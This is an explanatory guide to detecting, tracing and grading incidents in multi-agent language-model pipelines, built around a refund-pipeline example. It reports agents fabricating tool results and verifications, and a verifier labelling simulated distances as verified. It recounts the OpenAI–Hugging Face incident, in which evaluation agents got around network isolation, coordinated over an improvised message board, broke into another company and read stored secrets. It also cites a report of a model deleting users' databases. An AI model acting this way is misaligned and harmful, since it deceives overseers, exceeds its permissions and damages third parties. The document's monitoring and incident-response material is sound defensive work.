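Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to measure how common this pattern is. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at research questions by two systems, Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. Magentic-One has an orchestrator that directs a web agent, a file agent, a coder and a terminal agent, while CaptainAgent has a manager that assembles a team of experts for each question. The other seven runs came from MAD, a collection of logs from various systems.

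The researchers gave each run to a separate instance of Anthropic's model Claude, with a written protocol of 38 fields. Claude read the whole run and recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. It also recorded whether anything before the symptom contradicted the error, whether any agent or tool detected it, and what happened next. For each entry that named a step, Claude had to cite a place in the log so a reader could check it.

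In the Who&When runs, the error originated a median of 18% of the way through the run. The symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps later, or 67% of the run, and the longest gap was 126 steps. Wang and colleagues also cite an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs, in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later.

Across all 95 runs, 42% of the original errors were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as a lookup result or a verification the agent never carried out. In some of these, the agent gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real file path, and the tool reported success. Misread or dropped observations made up 11%, and they took a median of 8.5 steps to produce a symptom, compared with 5 for fabrications. The error usually began in a plan, a fact sheet or a belief about what a page showed. It then commonly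 passed into a message to another agent, and from there into an action.

The findings on evidence and detection matter most for incident response:

| What the run contained | Runs |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the error, before the symptom | 68 of 95 (72%) |
| Evidence that an agent acted on | 7 of those 68 |
| Evidence that an agent acknowledged without changing course | 19 of those 68 |
| Evidence in an agent's input that no agent mentioned | 41 of those 68 |
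| A deviation flagged by an agent, tool or verifier | 29 of 95 (31%) |
| A response, usually a new plan or a retry | 34 of 95 |
| A response that fully removed the wrong state | 0 of 95 |

In 88% of the runs that contained contradicting evidence, no agent acted on it. In one case, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. When agents did respond, they typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. Magentic-One's orchestrator, for example, detected many loops, but they returned in a different form.

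The annotator also judged from the logs which controls would have caught or prevented each error. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored would have caught 74% of the errors. The most direct control was most often provenance, a record of where each stored fact came from, because a rule against storing unsourced claims would have stopped most of the fabrications. Nobody tested these judgements by rerunning the agents with the controls in place.

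### How far the annotation study can be trusted

The study did not measure agreement between Claude and human annotators using the same protocol. The nearest check is a comparison with the human labels in Who&When, which mark the decisive step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. The step Claude marked as the error's origin matched the decisive step in 40 of 88 runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. When it came earlier, the plan or fact sheet usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the decisive step acted on it. Some of the difference arises because Claude's instructions were to find the earliest error.

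Wang, Bai and colleagues compared their own AI judge with human experts on 40 runs. The agreement score was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This result makes it more plausible that a model can do this kind of work, but it doesn't validate the Villanova labels.

Both collections are also limited to failed runs. If an agent had noticed and removed its error, the run would probably have succeeded and stayed out of the sample. The zero in the last row of the table therefore doesn't mean that agents never recover, and a team can't use it as the recovery rate in the three-state model. It does apply to failed runs, where a responder is likely to find the wrong state still in place, often alongside evidence that contradicts the error and sometimes an attempted repair.

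The study also provides little evidence about payments and other outside effects. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or third-party system, because the tasks were questions and programming exercises in isolated environments. The renamed account came from a different collection.

### A false figure passes through four agents

Failed runs show where errors began, but not how hard they were to spot at each stage. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted errors in a chain of four agents, knowing the correct value for each. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned the results into prose, and a reviewer checked the text for internal consistency. Each agent after the first received only the text from the one before it.

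Across 140 questions, the researchers altered 346 figures immediately after the first agent's step. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. In their example, a false cost figure of $71.2 billion for Boeing replaces the true $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates a growth rate from the false figure, the writer reports "significant cost headwinds", and the reviewer, which has no access to the filings, approves the text.

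Singh and Pawar had GPT-4o check each agent's output for suspicious claims without seeing any sources, and they used a simple program to compare the numbers in the output with the true ones.

| Output tested | Found by GPT-4o | Found by number matching | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
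| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the loss occurred in the first two handoffs, from figure to calculation and from calculation to prose, and the reviewer changed little.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the position of the checks. Without any check, 60.7% of the false figures survived into the final report. With one check after the last agent, 58.4% survived, and with a check after every handoff, 16.2% did. This comparison understates the value of late checks because no agent came after the final check to make corrections. That check could therefore hardly lower the survival rate, even though number matching could still find two thirds of the false figures at that point. A check just before the shop's payment step would not have this limitation.

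Singh and Pawar also calculate how likely an error is to escape each check. The three checks flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the figures, which gives escape rates of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. The researchers multiply these to predict survival:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The measured rate was 16.2%, and the paper attributes the gap to reformatted numbers that the checks missed. A more basic problem is that multiplying the rates works only if each rate covers just the errors that got past the previous check, and the published rates appear to be shares of all 346 figures. Only 24.6% of the false figures were still in the text when it reached the third check, so that check flagged more than 40% of the false figures it could have found. The escape rate of 89.3% therefore overstates how often errors in prose go undetected.

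Singh and Pawar recommend checking just before any step that turns a verifiable fact into something harder to verify. This advice is better supported than the formula. The first check alone flagged 75.4% of the false figures, and all three together flagged 76.9%. They also recommend checking where parallel results merge and whenever an agent writes to its long-term memory, although they tested neither. For the shop, the best place to check is directly after step 3, while the return date and the policy text are still available.

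Such a check needs the sources. When Singh and Pawar tested models without them on the first agent's output, the models caught between 51.4% (Llama 3 70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5-397B) of the false figures. The models missed more dollar amounts than percentages, because a 13% error in a large company's costs looks plausible, as would a refund that is 13% too high.

Flagging an error also did not always fix it. In about a third of the interventions, the next agent dropped the false figure but did not use the correct one. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the agent's input instead of attaching a note about it.

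### Whether later agents repair the first one's mistake

Many pipelines begin with a planner, so an error there can affect every later step. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner, executor and critic on 673 multiple-choice questions covering programming, logic and standardised tests. Barrak concludes that the vast majority of unrecoverable failures began with the planner. The planner's error rate ranged from 0.8% (Gemini on programming) to 40.5% (GPT-4o on standardised tests).

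However, the design inflates the planner's share. The "plan" was a first answer to the question, one letter from A to E. If the final answer was wrong, the rule assigned blame to the planner unless a later agent had changed a right answer to a wrong one. A question too hard for all three models therefore counted as a planning failure, even though the executor might have failed on it without any plan.

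Barrak's figures also suggest that later agents repair early errors when they can solve what the first agent could not. On the standardised tests, GPT-4o as planner gave a wrong first answer in 213 of 526 runs. The published accuracies imply that only about 84 runs ended wrong, so on balance, later agents corrected roughly 60% of its mistakes. With Gemini, the strongest of the three models, as planner, 58 of 789 first answers were wrong and about 57 runs ended wrong. If the shop uses the same model for every step, it can expect little of this kind of repair.

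### Predicting how far an error will spread

A team would like to know which agents pass errors on before an incident happens. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to predict this from the behaviour of individual agents. They ran each question twice, once in its original form and once with a planted error. Another model then scored, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the input and output of each agent had changed. The researchers used these scores to estimate two relations for every agent:

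- change in input = A × (planted change and changes in earlier agents' outputs)
- change in output = M × change in input

A and M are matrices because the researchers tracked four kinds of error, including factual errors and hallucinations, and one kind can lead to another. With only one kind of error, M would be a single number. An agent with M = 0.5 would halve the change it receives, and one with M = 1.2 would increase it by 20%. A chain of three agents with M values of 0.9, 0.5 and 1.2 would pass on 54% of the original change, if each agent received the previous one's output unaltered.

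The researchers tested the method on three Qwen models in six workflows, including a chain, a debate and a hierarchy. They ranked the test conditions by how strongly the planted error changed the final output. The correlation between the predicted and measured rankings was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct estimate that ignored the steps in between. The method's predictions of the size of the change were only slightly more accurate than the direct estimate, with an average error of 0.22–0.24 against 0.25–0.26. A team could use such measurements to decide which agent needs a check first, but not to forecast the number of wrong refunds, because the scores measure changes in content, not the probability of failure.

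### Chains, coordinators and shared memory

How the agents are arranged determines which of them receive an error. Following a classification by Guo and colleagues, *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists four common arrangements: layers, a central agent, direct contact between agents, and a shared pool of messages. The refund pipeline is a chain, the simplest layered arrangement.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim and counted the agents that came to rely on it. An agent counted if its output stated the claim or would have been invalid without it. In their model, an agent with k neighbours that all hold the claim adopts it in the next round with probability

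1 − (1 − β)^k

where β is the chance that one neighbour passes it on. In a chain, an agent hears from only one neighbour, but β was 0.92. Where all agents exchanged messages, β was only 0.37, yet an agent surrounded by four believers would still adopt the claim with a probability of 84%. Agents rarely gave up a claim once they held it. The fitted rate at which they did so was at most 2.5% per round.

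*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models agreed with each other almost completely and corrected almost none of their errors, while small models stayed more independent. A stronger model may therefore make fewer mistakes of its own but be no better at rejecting another model's.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of arrangements. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with the same tools, prompts and computing budget for each arrangement. The table shows its results beside those of Xie and colleagues.

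| Arrangement | Agents that adopted a planted claim (Xie and colleagues) | Error amplification in the run logs (Kim and colleagues) | Relative change in success on a sequential planning task, against a single agent (Kim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 92% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Central coordinator | 100% | 4.4 | −50% |
| All agents exchange messages | 98% | 7.8 | −42% |
| Coordinator plus some direct contact | Not tested | 5.1 | −39% |
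| Parallel agents without contact | Not tested | 17.2 | −70% |

The figure of 17.2 is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that parallel agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues estimated it from the text that the agents produced, as a measure of the extra work that failures of coordination cause. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) includes a proof that limits the ratio of failure rates. If n independent agents each fail with probability p, and one surviving error spoils the result, the group fails with probability

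1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np

so it can't fail more than n times as often as one agent. The teams in the experiment had no more than four agents.

Kim and colleagues put the actual ratio of error rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. Parallel agents that did not communicate succeeded in 37.0% of tasks on average, compared with 46.6% for single agents, so they failed about 1.2 times as often. Once the researchers accounted for other features of coordination, error amplification no longer predicted success. The ranking of arrangements is still informative, but the amplification factors are a poor basis for estimating losses.

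A coordinator can stop a worker's error if it checks the work, but whatever it accepts or gets wrong itself can reach every agent. Kim and colleagues credit the coordinator with catching errors before it combines the results, but when the other experiment used a coordinator, every agent ended up with the false claim. In a fifth of the CaptainAgent runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the manager gave its team the wrong task, so the experts never worked on the real question.

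Yu and colleagues found the same contrast between shared and local errors. An error planted in an input that all the agents shared lowered accuracy by 16–27 percentage points on average across the six workflows, compared with about 2–4 points for an error planted at one agent. Their largest model started with the highest accuracy and still lost 21–33 points to shared errors.

None of these experiments tested parallel agents with a lasting shared memory. The closest arrangement they tested is the one in which all agents exchange messages. A shared memory adds a further danger because it can outlast the run. If a refund agent saves the error "return limit: 60 days" where other agents will look it up, any of the next day's 1,000 runs may start with it.

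Splitting work among agents can still help. On a financial analysis test, where agents could study different aspects of a company separately, a coordinator raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. But all the multi-agent arrangements did worse than a single agent on the planning task, where each action depended on the last. Refunds resemble the planning task more closely.

### Working back from the symptom

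The step that looks most abnormal is often only passing on an error. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function in a workflow and tried to identify which agent it was. Picking the agent with the largest change in behaviour succeeded in 43% of cases. Their own method first subtracts the part of each agent's decline that the decline of earlier agents explains:

own decline = measured decline − share inherited from earlier agents

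Suppose quality falls by 0.5 at step 3 and by 0.4 at step 4, and past runs show that step 4 inherits 70% of any decline in step 3. Of step 4's decline, 0.35 is inherited and only 0.05 is new, so step 3 is the one to investigate. Separating inherited from new decline in this way found the right agent in 77% of cases. In a related test, restoring the original instructions of only the agent this method selected raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.31, close to the undamaged workflow's 0.32.

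A responder seldom has an undamaged copy of the same run to compare with, but can still trace the error through the trajectory. For a wrong refund, the responder starts at the payment and works back one step at a time, comparing each output with that step's inputs and with the original order and policy. The error began at the step that produced a wrong output from correct inputs. The responder must then work forward from that step and list every message, file, memory entry and payment that relied on the error, including those on branches that never showed a symptom.

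Investigators should keep looking after they find a fault that explains the failure, because in 34 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a second, causally independent fault also contributed. The distance between an error's origin and its symptom varies, and in a short run they may be in neighbouring steps. Usually, the step where the symptom appears is not the one to repair. If the shop recovers the money and corrects the ledger but leaves the 60-day limit in the notes that step 3 reads, the next customer who returns shoes after 45 days will get a refund too.

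## Recognising an incident when no component has crashed

A responder can trace an error back from its symptom only after somebody has noticed the symptom. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, point out that applications built on language models tend to fail without the explicit symptoms of ordinary software defects. Their paper is about attacks, but the shoe refund failed in the same way. The shop therefore has to search for such failures and decide beforehand which findings count as an incident.

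### Seven signals and what each one misses

| Signal | What it could show at the shop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome audit: a person compares finished runs with the order and the policy | Wrong refunds, whichever step caused them | Every wrong refund outside the sample |
| Step check: code or a person compares one step's output with the real records | A 45-day return approved under a 30-day limit | Errors in steps that nobody checks |
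| Loops and stalls | An agent that fetches the same order 40 times, or waits for a reply that can't come | Runs that go wrong quickly and finish on time |
| Unusual tool use | Two payment calls in one run, or an attempt to issue store credit | A wrong value sent through the usual tools in the usual order |
| Spending | A jump in the model bill or in the day's total refunds | Small errors spread over many runs |
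| Complaints | Refused or underpaid refunds | Overpayments, which few customers report |
| Reports from other companies | Messages or payments that reached the wrong party | Anything the other company hasn't noticed or can't trace to the shop |

The reliability of a step check depends on the record it uses. After step 8, the harness should check with the bank that exactly one payment exists for this order and amount, instead of relying on the agent's statement that it paid. In the run with the renamed account, comparing the recipient with the company directory would have exposed the mistake. Agents left such evidence unused in many other runs too. Zhang and colleagues also suggest checking whether a tool's output has unexpected fields, the wrong data type or an unusual length. Those checks are easy to run, but they test only the format.

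The harness can detect loops with simple counters, such as the number of tool calls in a run or the time since anything changed. The limits need some thought because normal runs can exceed them too. If a pipeline handles about 1,000 normal refunds a day and 99% finish within 25 calls, an alarm at the 26th call will go off for about ten of them.

Total spending is a coarse signal. If step 3 began approving an extra 5% of requests, the shop would make at most 50 more payments a day, and a sale or a badly made batch of shoes could easily have the same effect. The total is more useful alongside a list of recent changes. Zhang and colleagues name a shift in incoming requests, a refreshed search index and a changed configuration among the sources of drift. If the harness records the version of the model, prompt and policy text with every run, an analyst can see whether a signal moved when one of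 them changed.

People can miss incidents even when they work alongside the agents. According to AiNews, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to review tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. The review found every incident that employees had reported, as well as others that they had not. It does not show how many incidents both the employees and the model missed.

Reports from other companies have a similar weakness. In October 2026 OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). An operator that waited to hear from such organisations would need each of them to notice the activity and trace it to the right company.

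### How long a change in step 3 stays hidden

Suppose a member of staff shortens the prompt for step 3, and its reliability falls from 98% to 93%. The other nine steps stay at 98%. End-to-end success is now

0.98^9 × 0.93 = 77.5%

compared with 81.7% before, and failed runs rise from 183 to 225 a day. The final check still catches 90% of them, so silent failures rise only from about 18 to 22 a day.

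The daily count also varies by chance. For rare and independent events, the standard deviation, which measures the usual size of this variation, is about the square root of the average count. Here it is about 4.3, so a rise of 4.2 looks like an ordinary bad day. Over d days the extra failures add up to 4.2d, while the standard deviation grows only to 4.3√d. A common threshold for an alarm is three standard deviations, which the rise reaches when

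4.2d = 3 × 4.3√d

or after roughly ten days. By then about 225 refunds have gone wrong without a flag, about 42 of them because of the change. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the shop finds every silent failure on the day it happens.

A realistic outcome audit takes much longer to reveal the change. If an auditor opens 100 of the runs reported as successes each day, the average number of wrong ones rises from 2.2 to 2.8, which would take about seven weeks to show by the same calculation.

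The auditor could instead pick 100 runs at random and check only step 3, comparing the decision with the order and the policy. The change then raises the average number of errors found per day from two to seven. The standard deviation before the change was 1.4, so the alarm threshold is 6.2, and seven errors in a day will trigger the alarm. The chance of this is 56% on the first day and 80% by the end of the second. The auditor opens as many files as before, but errors from the other nine steps no longer hide the change.

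The shop should also chart the number of runs that its final check flags each day. This would rise from about 165 to 202, an increase of slightly more than three standard deviations on the first day, but only if the check catches the new mistake. If the check uses the same shortened prompt and makes the same mistake, the number of flags hardly changes and silent failures jump to about 60 a day. A rise in flags also doesn't show which step has changed.

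Auditing 100 runs for each of ten steps would take a lot of reading. Ordinary code can compare the order, amount, payment and ledger entry with the records in all 1,000 runs, so people only have to audit the few steps that need judgement. The shop can also audit more runs on the day it changes a prompt. If it audits 300 runs of step 3 that day instead of 100, its chance of detecting the fall on the first day rises to more than 95%.

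### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of cybersecurity skills, and were not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI gives the sequence of observations and decisions in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

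| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they decided or did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response remained unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool reported scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
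| 4–5 July | A shared internal service failed late on 4 July, and after an alert the next day responders found signs of an administrator-level compromise | They opened a security incident, took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 5–7 July | Responders had identified some of the weaknesses in the service | They made partial fixes and rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
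| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not notice that its agents were compromising Hugging Face | None |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a security incident | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | At 12:03 UTC a security tool reported unusual activity involving internal identities | Responders investigated, and at 17:37 began stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
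| 20 July | Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found in its agents' files | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, informed Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |
| 21 July | The link to Hugging Face was now clear | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |
| 23–29 July | On 29 July staff found one more copy from the same model family still running | OpenAI had reported the family's workloads shut down by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and it now shut down the remaining copy |

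Before the intrusion, staff had seen parts of the problem on three occasions. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board. Eight days later, the leaders dealing with the outage did not know the board existed or understand why communication between the agents mattered.

The outage led to the most decisive of these early responses, because a component had failed in a way that ordinary monitoring detects. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt service online by 01:16 the next morning. The repair did not address the behaviour of the agents that were about to use the service again. On 8 July, a day after evaluations resumed, agents had both internet access and a new message board.

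On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. During that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. The responders did not yet know of any connection with Hugging Face. They found it the next day, seven days after the intrusion ended, by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had seen the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

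OpenAI already had monitors that read its agents' written reasoning, but it acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they did not run on the evaluations in question. The post says that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report published the same day says "could have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the signals as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reaches a similar judgement.

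Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7–13 July. Their independent report therefore does not cover the observation in May, the decision on 27 June or the response after 19 July.

Unlike the shop with the refund pipeline, OpenAI had asked its agents to find security weaknesses and had removed the safeguards it uses in its products. The shop's agent is unlikely to break into another company, but the shop could easily mishandle evidence in the same way. One employee might notice an odd approval and another might restart a failed service, without either hearing about the other event.

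OpenAI has since changed who must act on an alert and how quickly. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning behaviour, and it calls them at any hour for the most severe alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the on-call staff considered whether they needed to stop the evaluation, whereas under the new rule they would have needed a good reason to let it continue. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers.

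Later figures suggest that detection has become faster. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system in which several layers of automated review come before the human response. OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity through this system and found that an alert would have come about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their test environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

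The replay is limited evidence because it is OpenAI's own reconstruction. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news article, notes that no independent validation has appeared. While investigating the incident, OpenAI had also improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved, so their success on the same events is little evidence of how well they would detect unfamiliar ones.

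In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still in progress.

### Rules for declaring an incident

Anyone who works with the pipeline, including customer service staff and accountants, should be able to declare an incident, and so should an automated monitor. The declaration should require only a description of what happened and, if possible, the run number. If people had to explain the cause first, they would wait to declare the incident, and the cause of a silent failure may take days to find. Only the incident commander should be able to cancel a declaration, and only with a written reason.

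Declaring an incident and stopping the pipeline are separate decisions, and the protocol should name who makes each one. OpenAI plans to specify who can pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart after a model misbehaves. The shop could also put a time limit, such as 24 hours, on any decision to keep running, so that someone has to look at the evidence again before renewing it.

A single wrong refund should not normally count as an incident. The pipeline produces about 18 silent failures on an ordinary day, and declaring an incident for each one would make the word meaningless. Staff should correct the refund, record it and add it to the count for the step where the error began. The shop declares an incident when that count crosses its alarm threshold.

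Some events are serious enough to justify a declaration the first time they happen:

- An agent uses a system that is not part of its task, or gets around a restriction. The forbidden internet access in May would have met this condition.
- Agents exchange information through a channel that nobody set up for them.
- An agent deletes or overwrites records without permission.
- Staff find an error in something that other runs read, such as a prompt, a policy note or a shared memory.
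- An agent makes an unauthorised payment above an agreed amount.
- Another organisation reports activity by the shop's agents on its systems.

An entry in the OECD's collection of AI incidents illustrates the rule on deletion. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes reports that the model deleted users' files and whole operational databases without consent, and classifies them as an incident. The classification is machine-written and based on press coverage, so it is weak evidence about what happened. But an operator that received such a report about its own agent should treat it as an incident without waiting for a second deletion.

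A fixed list also leaves less room for argument over what kind of event has occurred. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI distinguished an event with security consequences for a third party from one that seemed to the company like a research finding. That distinction may be reasonable for a laboratory, but in a business pipeline, staff can declare an unexpected action an incident first and study it afterwards. They should also record when each report arrived, because some legal deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an event.

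The protocol also needs a way to link related anomalies. Staff should log every report, however minor, in one register, with the run, the model and prompt versions, the credentials and the systems involved. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording when one agent's output becomes another's input, which would let staff find other runs that relied on the same wrong output. If a new anomaly shares any of these details with an earlier one, staff should treat both as one case until someone shows they are unrelated. They should declare an incident when a case has a second anomaly, even if neither anomaly would have justified it alone.

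A search of the register has to cover a long enough period. When the alert of 27 June arrived, the observation from May was 32 days old, so a search of the previous 30 days would have missed it. If the search had covered 90 days and the register had included an entry for the message board, the leaders of the July response would have had all three events in one case. They might still have resumed the evaluations, but they would have known that the outage was part of a longer pattern.

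### The price of false alarms

With a lower alarm threshold, the shop detects real changes sooner but gets more false alarms. It can calculate both effects for the daily audit of 100 runs at step 3, assuming that errors are independent and that the auditor makes no mistakes.

| Errors that trigger the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Chance of detecting the fall to 93% on the first day | Chance by the end of the second day |
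|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 20 days | 84% | 97% |
| 6 or more | 9 weeks | 71% | 92% |
| 7 or more | 8 months | 56% | 80% |

Suppose a real change of this size happens four times a year. With the threshold at seven errors, the shop can expect one or two false alarms a year, so most alarms will be genuine. Lowering the threshold to five raises that to about 18, and fewer than one alarm in five will be genuine. If the shop kept a separate chart for each of the ten steps, all with a threshold of five, it would have a false alarm about every two days, and staff would soon have reason to ignore the alarms.

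One remedy is to run a second, more careful check before an alarm calls anyone. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes how OpenAI does this. The first layer of its monitoring accepts some false alarms to miss less. A model then reviews what that layer has flagged, and if the activity still looks suspicious, an investigative agent examines the wider record. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the first layer did not flag for further review, to help find what that layer misses. On a smaller scale, when an audit at the shop finds five errors, the auditor could read another 100 runs before calling anyone.

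The right threshold depends on what a false alarm costs. A 30-minute pause would delay about 21 refund requests, which most customers would hardly notice. If p is the chance that an alarm is genuine, L the loss that a pause would prevent and C the cost of the pause, then pausing is worthwhile when

p × L > C

Suppose a pause and a short investigation cost $150 and the average wrong refund costs $60. Even if only 18% of alarms are genuine, pausing on every alarm breaks even when each real change would otherwise cause about 14 wrong refunds. The fall in step 3 adds about 42 failed runs a day, so if each one leads to a wrong refund, the shop would make 14 of them in about eight hours.

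## Grading severity and deciding whom to notify

Once someone has declared an incident, a duty officer must decide how fast people should respond, whether to stop the agents immediately and whom to tell outside the team. IT teams base these decisions on a severity grade, which they usually assign within minutes on incomplete information. This practice also suits agent pipelines, but under the usual criteria a serious agent incident can receive the lowest grade.

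### Why outage is a poor measure of severity

Many IT severity scales have four levels, from most to least severe: a complete outage that affects every user, a serious loss of service, a fault that affects a few users, and a warning sign that no user has noticed. tianpan.co's *The AI Incident Severity Taxonomy* (2026), a post on a personal blog, points out that such scales suit visible, persistent failures because they define severity by scope and duration.

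The 60-day mistake in step 3 interrupts no service, so it gets the lowest grade or none. An hour-long outage of the payment service stops the whole pipeline and gets the highest grade, although its only effect is that about 42 customers receive their money late.

Severity is also harder to grade because a language model can give different outputs for the same input. tianpan.co gives the example of an error that appears in 30% of attempts with the same input. A duty officer who repeats the request three times has a 34% chance of seeing three correct answers, and may then close the case as a one-off. If every request has the same 30% chance of failing, the shop will have about 300 failures that day.

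### Six questions for the duty officer

NIST's factors for ranking incidents already include recoverability as well as outage. For an agent pipeline, the officer needs to answer six questions, each with a test that takes a few minutes if the harness keeps good logs.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Can staff undo the effects? | Name the procedure and the person who can carry it out, and confirm that any backup exists |
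| Are agents still acting on the fault? | Look in the harness for running, queued and scheduled runs, including retries and other copies of the agent |
| How far has the wrong state spread? | Count the runs since the faulty prompt, file or memory entry last changed, and list the other systems that read it |
| Does the incident affect anyone outside? | List the payments, messages and calls to other organisations in those runs |
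| Did the agent exceed its permission? | Compare the tools, accounts and records it used with the written list for its task |
| How long did the fault go unseen? | Measure the time from the first affected run to the first report |

If the officer can't name a procedure for undoing the effects within five minutes, or nobody has seen the backup, the effects should count as permanent until someone shows otherwise. Effects can count as reversible even if not everything returns exactly to its earlier state. Nobody can unsend an email, but a correction usually settles the matter.

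Responders have to search for active agents beyond the reported run. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI overlooked one running copy for days.

Simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on the spread that is good enough for a first severity grade. If a staff member changed the prompt at 9:00, at most about 250 runs have used the new prompt by 15:00. Staff can replace this limit with an exact count later, starting with the runs that have passed step 8.

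It is easy to confuse an agent making a mistake with an agent exceeding its permission. The shop authorised its agent to decide on refunds, so wrongly approving one is a mistake within its permission. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" went beyond what its task allowed. An attempt that a control blocked should count too, because another run may make the same attempt where no control exists. Meghnagi and colleagues would also base severity partly on what the model could have reached, which the officer can often tell from the credentials. An incident involving a login that can only display packing lists is less serious than one involving a login that can also change prices.

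Time matters partly because effects become harder to undo as customers spend overpayments and other records come to depend on an incorrect record. A fault that stayed hidden for weeks has also passed every check the shop ran in that time, so the first count of affected runs is probably too low.

### Accepted errors and incidents

The shop can leave its everyday silent failures undeclared only if someone has accepted them beforehand. At $60 each, the usual 18 failures would cost about $1,080 a day, or roughly $390,000 a year. The manager responsible for refunds should know that figure and either accept it in writing or pay for a better check.

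A written acceptance needs an error rate, a limit on the size of each error, and a list of errors that it doesn't cover. The shop might accept an average of up to 20 undetected wrong refunds a day over a month, none above $200, and none that involve a system outside the agent's task. An error that exceeds the size limit or is on the excluded list is an incident even on a day with few errors. Nobody should be able to raise the accepted rate while an incident is open, since they could then close the incident without fixing the problem.

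The total can also look normal while the errors disproportionately affect one group of people. Suppose staff trace 18 failures, which is within the accepted rate, and find that eight concern requests in Spanish, although only 12% of all requests are in Spanish. Chance alone would produce a result at least this uneven about six times in 10,000. The errors probably share a cause, so the shop should treat them as an incident.

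The example company in Microsoft's training unit uses a fixed threshold and declares a major incident when agents produce incorrect outputs more than 10% of the time. Whether the refund pipeline crosses that threshold depends on which outputs staff count. If they count every failed run, the usual share is 18%, so the shop would have a major incident every day. If they count only the wrong runs among those reported as successes, the share stays below 3% even after the fall in step 3. The 10% threshold would then miss the fall, but a threshold based on the pipeline's own usual rate would detect it.

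### Three published scales

The same training unit grades incidents at Adventure Works, a fictional retailer, mainly by blocked customers and lost revenue. The *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit instead grades incidents mainly by harm and broken rules.

The third scale comes from OWASP's incident response guide, as summarised by Meghnagi and colleagues. Staff score an incident from 1 to 4 in each of five categories: the AI's function and performance, data integrity and confidentiality, availability, reputation and finance, and the effort needed to put things right. The highest of the five scores becomes the incident's grade.

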